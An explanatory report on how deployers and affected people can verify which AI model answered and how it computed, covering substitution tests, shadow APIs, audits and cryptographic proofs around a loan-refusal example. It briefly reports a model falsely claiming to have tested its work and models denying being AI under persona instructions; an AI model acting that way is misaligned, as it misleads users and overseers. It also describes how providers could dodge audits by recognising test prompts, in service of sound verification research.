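# Verifying AI decisions without access to the model: audits, logs, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

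## What happens between a request and a reply, and what the user can see

Many organisations that use AI to make decisions about people send requests over the internet to another company, the provider, which runs the model on its own servers and sends back text. The organisation making the request is the deployer. The individual it decides about is the affected person, who may have no account with the provider and may never learn its name.

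A model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running the model on an input is called inference. The provider keeps the weights and runs inference on its own machines, so the deployer sees only the reply, and the affected person usually sees less. Several methods could let them check more: testing the model from outside, auditing the system around it, keeping logs, using hardware that reports what it runs, repeating the computation, and attaching cryptographic proofs to replies.

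*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that customers who reach models through resellers and hosting companies have no technical way to confirm which model is answering. It also reports that recent audits found that a substantial fraction of commercial services departed from the vendor's reference weights.

### A refused loan

This report uses one hypothetical case to illustrate all the methods. A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software sends her application to a hosted model with instructions to assess it. The model recommends refusing the loan and gives a few sentences of explanation. A loan officer follows the recommendation, and the bank writes to tell her. She disputes the decision.

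The applicant holds a copy of what she submitted and the bank's letter. The bank, as deployer, holds her application, its own instructions to the model, its lending policy, any credit records it looked up, and the reply, if its software saved them. It does not hold the weights, and neither it nor the applicant can inspect the computation. The provider holds the weights, the software that runs them and the server records of the request, but it knows nothing about the applicant beyond the text the bank sent.

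### The path of one request

The applicant sees none of the steps below. The bank sees some of them.

| Step | Who controls it | What the bank can see |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The bank; the provider may add its own | Its own text, plus any additions the provider discloses |
| Retrieved documents | The bank | The documents, if its software keeps copies |
| Routing to a model version | The provider | The model name that comes back with the reply |
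| Filters | The provider | A notice of a block or a change of model, if the provider sends one |
| Inference | The provider | Nothing |
| Random choice of words | The provider, within settings the bank may send | The settings, but not the draw |
| Reply | The provider | The text |

The bank's software first assembles the input. It places instructions, often called a system prompt, before the application to set the model's task, the policy to apply and the format of the answer. It may also search the bank's files and add what it finds, such as a credit record. If the search returns the record of someone else with the same name, the software adds it just as it would the right one. The model receives all of this as one long text.

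Small changes to the instructions can affect a model's performance. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left the model's weights unchanged but added a line to the instructions in its programming tool Claude Code to limit the length of answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line after four days, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

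The provider's software then routes the bank's request, deciding which version of the model the requested name refers to at that moment and which machines will run it. The reply usually includes a model name too, but as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, a displayed name is only the provider's claim.

Filters, usually smaller models called classifiers, scan a request for forbidden or risky topics and can change its route again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of rival frontier models. When a filter flags a request in the consumer apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release) answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a stated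 reason, unless its developer has opted in to the automatic switch.

The card originally said that the safeguards against frontier model development would "not be visible to the user", according to the wording preserved by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Fable 5 would have kept answering, but less well. The methods included rewriting the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal state in a chosen direction) and making small adjustments to the weights. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic replaced this with the visible switch within 48 hours, after strong public criticism.

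The public learned of the plan because Anthropic published it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes that a provider could apply an undeclared change to one demographic group or one person, then withdraw it quickly, leaving outsiders very little chance of noticing. The essay argues that this is feasible, but I see no evidence in it that any provider has done so.

Then the chips run the model, which produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every position, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The provider chooses how precisely to store and compute the model's numbers. Lowering the precision, called quantisation, saves memory and money but slightly changes the probabilities.

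Software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely candidates. Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.6 and "approve" 0.4 at the deciding word. Of ten applicants with identical files, about four would be approved and the rest refused. The bank can ask for the most probable token every time, though small differences in the arithmetic may still change the result. The finished text goes back to the bank, whose own software and staff turn it into a decision.

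### Identity, execution and justification

When the applicant asks how the bank reached its decision, she is asking three questions: which model produced the answer (identity), whether the provider ran the stated computation on her input (execution), and whether the decision was accurate, fair and lawful (justification).

Whether the right model ran as described, whether its decision was correct and whether that decision was lawful are separate questions. Suppose a loan applicant earns 4,200 a month but a clerk types 2,400. If the right model, run exactly as described, recommends refusal because of the typo, the decision is still wrong. A cheaper model substituted for the right one might reach the same decision as a careful loan officer. Grace Kind's blog post on verifiable inference divides the technical guarantee into four conditions, all of which an unlawful refusal can meet: the input,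 the settings and the model each match what the customer sent or requested, and the output matches what the model generated.

A user can't verify which model produced a reply by asking it, because its answer is also generated text and hidden instructions can shape it. In one system card test, Anthropic gave its models the persona of a named human professional and had users probe whether they were talking to a person. Mythos 5 acknowledged being an AI in 99% of cases when the questions were mostly direct. The rate fell to 58% with stronger instructions and indirect questions, such as a request to verify professional credentials. The test didn't cover claims about model versions, but a version name seems no harder to fake.

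On execution, the model cannot see the routing or the chips, and its reports about its own work can be false. The same card describes a case in which Claude falsely claimed to have tested a piece of work end to end. On justification, the explanation the bank received may sound right without describing what produced the recommendation. Anthropic wrote that its tools for tracing a model's internal computation captured only a fraction of that computation even on short prompts, and that understanding the result took a few hours of human effort for prompts of tens of words, which are much shorter than a loan file.

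### Why outsiders cannot check

The most obvious obstacle is that the weights are secret. Leading providers treat them as their most valuable property, so the bank cannot run the same model elsewhere and compare the outputs.

Publishing the weights would help only those who could afford to run the model. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta has released, has 400 billion of them, or about 400 gigabytes at one byte each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes a benchmark that ran it on eight H100s, which are high-end data-centre processors. A bank could rent that hardware, but the applicant is unlikely to.

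Even a faithful re-run may give different words, because of the random draw and the arithmetic, so a mismatch does not by itself show a fault. Help Net Security notes that a reply from a cheaper model, or one that an intruder on the server had altered, would still read as competent, so users cannot rely on fluency to tell them that all is well.

The provider also holds the records that could settle the matter, and it decides what to keep and who can see it. Two real cases illustrate these obstacles.

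### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical score that compared the growth in their students' test results with the statewide average. A private company, SAS, calculated the score. The district corresponds to the bank in the loan example, SAS to the provider, and the teachers to the applicant.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district defined teachers' effectiveness by the score and aimed to retain no more than 15% of those it rated ineffective. A score of -2.01 put a teacher in the lowest category, while -1.99 did not.

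SAS withheld its source code and methods from both the district and the teachers as trade secrets. The district admitted that it neither verified the scores nor hired anyone to do so, and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. Each score also depended on other people's data, so correcting one teacher's record meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. For this reason, the district did not promptly correct even the mistakes it found.

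In May 2017 the court ruled that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and it allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go forward. It relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested. The court found a general description of EVAAS inadequate, as a description of the laboratory's methods had been in the earlier case. It reasoned that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the proper remedy was then to overturn the district's policy.

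The court rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of effective teaching. The constitutional test for that claim is lenient and allows governments to use imprecise methods. In a footnote, the court also distinguished between a score being correct because SAS had calculated it properly from the right data and being correct because it measured good teaching. This distinction is close to the one between execution and justification, and the teachers got past summary judgment only on execution.

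The case settled without a trial, as Loewus (2017) reported that October in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge the score. The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The ruling rested on constitutional duties that bind public bodies, so an applicant refused by a private bank would need other legal grounds.

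### Six weeks of degraded replies

The Houston district could at least say which system had produced a score. In August 2025, Claude users suspected a fault but could not identify it or prove it existed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs. On August 5 a routing error began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The other affected the random choice of words, because a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. An earlier fault in the same code came from mismatched numerical precision. Different parts of the computation ranked different tokens highest, and the most probable token was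 sometimes dropped.

On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the routing error much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Users gave conflicting reports because the rest had no misrouted messages, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

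Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), first described the bugs on September 9, five weeks after the routing error began, and the full explanation followed on September 17. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blogger's response, describes the mood among heavy users, who had noticed "dumber edits" and lost context for weeks and now had confirmation that they had not imagined it. Their certainty was not evidence, however, because users cannot tell a bug from deliberate cost-cutting or a run of bad luck.

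Anthropic also had trouble identifying the degradation. Its standard tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, which may well be true, but users had no way to check.

In its later report on Claude Code, Anthropic traced a month of similar complaints in spring 2026 to the length instruction, a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, and a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from a session. The first complaints again looked like ordinary variation, and internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

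### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most of the stronger methods rely on three tools from cryptography. One is the hash function, which takes data of any size, from a sentence to a full set of model weights, and computes a short, fixed-length string. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Hashing the same data always gives the same result, but changing even one digit of the data makes the hash unrecognisably different. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

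If the bank hashes the loan file on the day of the decision and gives the hash to a third party, it can later show that the file it produces in the dispute is the original. A hash held only by the bank is much weaker evidence, since the bank could alter the file and compute a new hash.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Any change to the message makes the check fail. If the provider signed each reply together with a hash of the request and the name of the model, the bank could prove to a court that the provider had claimed that model produced the reply to that request. The claim might still be false, because the provider could run a cheaper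 model and sign the name of the expensive one.

A commitment binds its maker to some data without revealing the data. In a simple version, the maker picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the data *m*, and publishes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*). To open the commitment, the maker reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The maker cannot swap in different data later, because it would need a second input with the same hash. The random number keeps the data hidden. Without it, anyone could work out the bank's decision from the commitment by hashing "approve" and "refuse" and seeing which one matched.

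Providers can similarly commit to weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that, to help check compliance with international agreements on AI, developers give an independent body commitments to the saved versions of their models without revealing the models.

A commitment to weights identifies a model but does not show that the model produced the loan recommendation. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) describes an attempt to show this with FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then attaches to each reply a short proof that the model with that fingerprint generated it. FlashProve's developers call it intermediate progress and do not consider it ready for production use.

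## Testing from outside which model is answering

FlashProve depends on the provider's cooperation. Without that cooperation, a customer can still send prompts and judge from the replies whether the named model would plausibly have written them. The aim is to detect model substitution, where a provider replaces the model it names with a substitute, such as another company's model, a smaller model from the same family, or a version of the named model quantised to save money.

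### Comparing two sets of replies

Because a model's replies are drawn at random, one reply proves little about which model is answering. A refusal is consistent with a model that refuses the loan 60% of the time, but also with many others. The customer has to compare distributions, meaning all the replies a model could give to a prompt and the probability of each.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this into a standard statistical problem. The null hypothesis is that, on the chosen prompts, the provider's replies come from the same distribution as the named model's. The tester samples replies from both, measures how far apart the samples are, and rejects the null hypothesis if the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The false-alarm rate, often set at 5%, is the probability of rejecting when the distributions are the same, and the power is the probability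 of rejecting when they differ. A test with low power passes almost every provider, honest or not, so a pass means little unless the tester knows the power is high.

The main difficulty is the number of possible replies. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two samples of 50-token replies may not have a single reply in common. Gao and colleagues therefore score how similar two replies are. Their most successful score, or kernel, *k*(*x*, *y*), counts the positions at which *x* and *y* have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each distribution with similarity between them:

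MMD²(*R*, *T*) = E[*k*(*r*, *r*′)] + E[*k*(*t*, *t*′)] − 2E[*k*(*r*, *t*)]

Here *r* and *r*′ are separate replies from the named model, *t* and *t*′ are separate replies from the provider, and E is the average over the random draws. If *R* = *T*, the three averages are equal and the total is zero.

Suppose each reply is a single word, "approve" or "refuse". The named model refuses 60% of the time and a substitute refuses 80%. Two replies from the named model match with probability 0.52, two from the substitute with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.56. MMD² is then 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

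A tester with limited samples can only estimate these averages, so the estimated gap between them will rarely be exactly zero, even for identical models. A permutation test shows how large a gap chance alone produces. The tester pools all the replies, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the gap, perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 shuffles give a gap at least as large as the original one, the p-value is about 0.012, and a tester working at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis.

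Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With about ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantised versions and versions that put a hidden watermark in their text. The test had much less power when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected complete swaps between models every time, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%. Because the kernel compares replies position by position, two different distributions can have an MMD of zero, in which case the test can't distinguish them.

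### Why mixing makes substitution hard to detect

A dishonest provider need not substitute every reply. Suppose it sends a share *q* of requests to a substitute with distribution *S* and the rest to the named model. The customer then samples from

*T* = (1 − *q*)*R* + *qS*

Every kernel of this kind corresponds to a way of turning a reply into a list of numbers, and MMD² is the squared distance between the average lists of the two distributions. Write these averages as μ. Averages mix in the same proportions as the replies, so

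μ(*T*) = (1 − *q*)μ(*R*) + *q*μ(*S*)

μ(*R*) − μ(*T*) = *q*[μ(*R*) − μ(*S*)]

Squaring the length of each side gives

MMD²(*R*, *T*) = *q*² MMD²(*R*, *S*)

In the one-word example, substituting 20% of replies instead of all of them cuts MMD² from 0.08 to 0.0032. The random error in the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of replies, so the tester needs about 1/*q*² times as many replies to detect the difference equally clearly. This is 25 times as many at *q* = 20% and 10,000 times as many at 1%.

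Whether mixing defeats the test depends on the provider's motive. The most expensive audit that Gao and colleagues ran cost 93 cents, so 25 times as much is about $23, which a bank could easily afford. If the provider substituted only 1% of replies, the audit would cost more than $9,000, but the provider would also gain only 1% of the possible saving. Mixing hides rare faults and targeted changes better than it hides cost-cutting. To detect the Claude routing error at its initial share of 0.8%, a tester would have needed more than 15,000 times as many replies.

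The provider may also choose which requests to send to a substitute model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) allows *q*, the probability of substitution, to vary with the prompt and the customer's past requests. If a provider can recognise test prompts and always sends them to the genuine model, *q* is zero for the tester, and no number of samples will reveal the substitution. A good test therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and changes them often.

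### Simpler checks and log probabilities

A classifier, a program trained to recognise each model's habits of style, can tell different models apart. But Cai and colleagues (2025), whose results Zhu and colleagues cite, found that classifiers fail to separate a model from its quantised version, and that asking a model what it is does not reveal its size, version or precision. Benchmark scores cannot replace a test of the output distribution either, because a cheaper model may score about as well on the chosen questions.

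Some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These are far more informative than the words alone. Suppose quantisation moves the probability of "refuse" from 0.60 to 0.58. A tester who sees only the words needs about 2,400 samples before that gap is twice the usual random error, while one who sees the probabilities can see it in a single reply. The tester still has to know the correct value and allow for small differences between machines. A dishonest provider could also report false figures, because it computes them itself. Many providers return no log probabilities, or only the top few.

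### One query per prompt

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test for customers who have an authentic copy of the model and don't want the provider to notice the testing. MMD needs several replies to the same prompt, and the provider may notice the repetition. The rank-based test sends each prompt to the provider once and to the local copy many times (100 in the experiments).

The tester scores each reply by how surprising its words are to the local copy. At each position, the copy ranks every possible token from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. The tester then finds where the provider's reply falls among the *m* local ones:

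*r* = (number of local scores below it + *U* × number of ties) / *m*

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the provider runs the same model, its replies are as likely to fall at the 10th percentile as at the 50th or the 90th, so over many prompts the values of *r* spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs another model, they tend to bunch. A standard statistic, Cramér–von Mises, measures the bunching by sorting the *n* values and comparing each with its expected place:

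ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ[(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank-based test with MMD, using real conversations as prompts and giving each test 100 queries to the provider. They scored each test by its average power over all values of *q* from 0 to 1. Against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rank-based test scored 0.392 and MMD 0.214. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both scored below 0.1. A test that ignored the replies and raised false alarms 5% of the time would score 0.05, so both tests barely detected 8-bit quantisation. The rank-based test was much better at detecting hidden instructions that removed a model's safety behaviour, scoring at least 0.85.

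A trial on commercial services exposed a weakness of comparing text position by position. MMD rejected Hugging Face's hosted Mistral model every time, but the rank-based test rarely did. The service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one place. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%. An auditor relying on the original result could have mistaken this formatting error for a different model.

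### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Neither test suits a bank that buys a secret model through a reseller, because the bank has no local copy and the reseller may legitimately add instructions or change settings. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this case. It asks about moderately obscure facts, on which one model repeats the same answer while others give different ones. Most models give the same answer to easy questions, such as the boiling point of water, and no model reliably answers the most obscure ones. A repeated wrong answer also works, because the test checks only whether the answers match the named model's.

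The tester first asks the official model to propose numerical facts on subjects such as chemistry and astronomy. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gives 126°C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The tester repeats each question under varied settings, discards those with unstable answers, and asks the rest again to measure how often the official model's new answers disagree with its earlier ones. For GPT-5.4 the rate was 1.6% on 317 questions. To be cautious, the method uses a 99% upper confidence bound on this rate, roughly 4%. The tester then puts the same questions to the reseller and calculates how likely its number of disagreements would be at that rate. With 317 valid answers, about 20 disagreements would be enough to reject the claim that the reseller is serving the official model.

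Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 commercial models. The test caught all 155 substitutions they counted as economically relevant, meaning that the substitute was in the same price tier as the named model or a cheaper one. It missed 13 of the 85 substitutions by a model from a more expensive tier, because a stronger model knows many of the same facts. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials that compared a model with itself. In September 2026 they repeated the self-comparison on 28 models, most of the original ones and 13 newer releases, again with no false alarms. With none in 44 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6%.

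They also added role instructions, retrieved documents and different randomness settings to five of the models. Their test again made no mistakes, while MMD raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. However, they invented the winning test, and MMD's alarms were in a sense correct, since the additions had changed the distribution of replies. MMD may be the better choice for a customer who wants to know whether anything has changed, but those alarms are useless to one who wants to know whether the reseller has swapped the model.

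Mixing is a problem for this test too. In simulations that replayed stored answers, two rounds of questions caught 95% of cases once the substituted share reached 15–34% for budget models, or 22–55% for models of similar class. Once the tester has prepared the questions, an audit costs about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the newer models. New questions are cheap to generate, so a provider cannot simply memorise a fixed list. It could still try to recognise the type of question, and the method is not guaranteed to catch a provider that does so perfectly.

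### How often services fail the tests

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model, in summer 2024. Nine companies were offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The failures may reflect quantisation, altered settings or faulty software, and none of them proves deceit. Together.ai passed every test although it had disclosed that it used quantisation. (Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai, which the paper discloses.)

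In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting its source, often to customers in countries the developers do not serve. They found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the services.

They examined three popular services in detail between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends prepared questions and finds the closest match to the replies in a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model, but the match was unusually weak. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini, at 9% above the official price, most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

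Some of the 11 mismatches behind the 45.83% figure are questionable. Four were with a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, a substitution that probably wouldn't save money. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official model on a hard mathematics test. An equality test also found that their replies differed from GPT-5's, so they probably did differ from the official model in some way, but a model as small as GLM-4-9B is unlikely to have scored that high.

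LLMmap's error rate matters even more. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3% false alarm rate on endpoints they had set up themselves, which would imply fewer than one false alarm in 24. But when Fang and colleagues tried LLMmap on their own 16 models, it wrongly rejected five, which would imply seven or eight in 24. The true number of substitutions could therefore be well below 11.

Fang and colleagues found a lower rate in their own field test. Across six reseller platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints failed, two of them narrowly. Six of the seven were advertised as serving Claude models, which were among the most expensive in the study.

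| Study | Services tested | Reference | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Nine hosts of open Llama models | Meta's published weights | 11 of 31 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three shadow APIs | Developers' official services | 11 of 24 |
| Fang and colleagues | Six reseller platforms | Selected hosts reached through OpenRouter | 7 of 28 |

None of these is a random sample of the market, so the rates are not estimates of how often an ordinary business customer gets the wrong model. Still, the problem is common enough to justify a test that costs less than a dollar.

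Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a shadow service's price and its loss of accuracy, so paying more may not help. But Fang and colleagues looked at seven platforms that sold the same Claude models at two prices, and found that the cheaper tier failed more often. For Claude Opus 4.6, the cheaper tier failed five times and the more expensive tier failed once.

A service can pass an identity test and still perform worse than normal. All three shadow services appeared to serve the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning short to save money. A bank would need to test separately whether the decisions are accurate and fair.

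### The need for a trusted reference

All these tests compare the suspect service with something the tester trusts. For an open model, this can be the published weights, run on the tester's own machines. For a closed model sold through a reseller, it is usually the developer's service.

Even that choice of reference requires some trust. Fang and colleagues reached their reference for Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenRouter, a routing service, which passed the questions to Amazon's hosted copy. Any fault along that path would have become part of the standard for judging everyone else. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that some of Amazon's Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights.

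If the bank buys from a developer that is the only host of its model, the bank has no independent reference to compare the service against. If the developer has served a quantised version since launch, every test will compare that version with itself and find no substitution. Checks that use the model's internal values can supply stronger evidence, but they need the provider to release or commit to more than the model's replies.

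The bank can still compare the service's current replies with ones from an earlier date, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This would reveal a change if it affected enough requests, but not whether the earlier version was the one advertised, or whether the change was an upgrade, a bug or a cut in costs. The bank also has to have collected the earlier replies before it had any reason for suspicion.

The loan applicant is in a worse position because she is disputing one reply, and these tests need tens or hundreds. They also describe how a service behaved while the tester was sampling it. By the time she complains, the bank can test only what the provider is serving then.

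## Auditing a system's decisions without seeing inside it

Even after confirming that it is reaching the right model, the bank in the loan example could still be using that model to refuse people unfairly. To find out, someone has to examine the decisions. In a behavioural audit, the auditor gives the system a set of cases, records the outcomes and compares them with a baseline fixed beforehand. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) notes that every audit needs such a baseline, for example a technical specification or a legal requirement. The bank's baseline might be that approval rates for men and women should differ by no more than two percentage points.

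### How a behavioural audit runs

The auditor first chooses the population, the people the audit should support conclusions about. This bank's applicants may differ from applicants nationally, and a system that treats one population evenly can treat another unevenly. The auditor must also decide what counts as the system. The bank's decisions depend on its instructions, the records it retrieves and its loan officers as well as the model, so testing the model alone misses much of what could cause a refusal.

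One way to assemble the cases is in pairs. The auditor copies an application, changes one detail, such as replacing the name with one that suggests another ethnic group, and submits both versions. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the system approves only the original 30 times, approves only the copy 10 times, and treats the two alike in the other 960. The changed name then lowers the approval rate by two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample) of about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

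Because the model samples its words at random, two runs on the same file can give different results, so the auditor may need to run each version several times.

Comparing pairs of applications that differ in one detail isolates the effect of that detail, but misses the effects of others that usually accompany it. If the system penalises postcodes where one ethnic group mostly lives, changing only the applicant's name will not reveal this. An auditor can instead sample ordinary applications from each group and compare approval rates. This captures the effect of postcodes, but also of differences in income or debt, so a gap shows that outcomes are unequal but does not explain why.

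Auditors usually report the gap either as the difference between the two approval rates, called the demographic parity gap, or as the lower rate divided by the higher one, called the impact ratio. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) mentions that New York City requires reports of impact ratios for hiring tools and that the federal four-fifths rule compares selection rates between groups. Under that rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of discrimination.

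### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the bank's system approves 70% of one group and 65% of another. An auditor who wants a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs this many cases in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual outcomes vary. With the bank's figures,

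*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

The auditor therefore needs about 2,740 cases in total. The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks, from about 350 cases per group to detect a difference between 70% and 60% to about 33,000 per group for 70% and 69%. A gap large enough for the auditor to detect may still pass the usual four-fifths test, since 65% divided by 70% is 0.93, well above the 0.8 threshold.

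Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.001. An auditor who sees 3,000 correct decisions can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million decisions. To lower that limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real applications and that the auditor can recognise a failure, which requires an independent way of knowing the right answer.

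These are conclusions about a population. If the system approves 700 of 1,000 men and 650 of 1,000 women with similar finances, the women receive 50 fewer approvals than they would at the men's rate. The audit does not show which of the 350 refused women would have been approved at that rate. The applicant in the loan example may be one of them, or the bank might have refused her under any fair system. Equal approval rates and a very low error rate would not settle her case either, because the system could still have made an error on her application. The audit may give her grounds to demand a review, but the reviewer would need evidence about her own application.

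### The dispute over access

So far the auditor has only sent cases and read the outcomes, which is black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from three deeper kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could add in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen inputs | Approval rates for each group |
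| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | How close a refusal was to an approval |
| White-box | The weights, the values inside the running model, and the ability to retrain it | A search for applications that make the model fail |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results and help from staff | Whether the developer already knew of a bias |

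Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are too weak when the stakes call for close scrutiny. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they will miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also cannot distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it.

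Auditors who can't see inside a system have particular difficulty explaining its decisions. They often alter an input and check whether the output changes, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such methods can fail to identify what caused a decision. The model's own explanations are no more reliable.

An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently. The auditor can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output, and follow those changes towards a failure instead of trying inputs one after another. Researchers used this method to develop attacks on an open model, then found that the attacks also worked on closed models such as GPT-4, where they were among the most effective.

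White-box access, meaning access to a model's internal values, can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Without white-box access, an auditor can only collect examples of the model not doing so. With it, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the internal values. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers. An auditor could run the same check for an applicant's ethnicity. A successful classifier would prove little, however, because a model can represent ethnicity internally without using it in the decision.

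In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access. Their main argument is that other materials, such as training data and code, are only indirect evidence of how a system behaves, because developers can use the same data or the same code to produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Black-box testing also protects trade secrets, and an auditor can repeat the same test after the developer changes the model's design. Outsiders can sometimes run the test without the company's cooperation or knowledge.

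The two papers disagree less than Casper and colleagues' title suggests. Cen and Alur accept that outside tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more than such tests. They give the example of Facebook's ranking system, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outside audit might have measured the spread of such posts but could not have traced the problem to the weighting.

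The access an auditor needs depends on the question. If a regulator wants to know whether the bank approves women less often than men, the outcomes are the best evidence and the weights add little. Internal access helps a great deal if the regulator wants assurance that no strange combination of facts will produce an absurd refusal, since 3,000 tests without one are only weak evidence of that.

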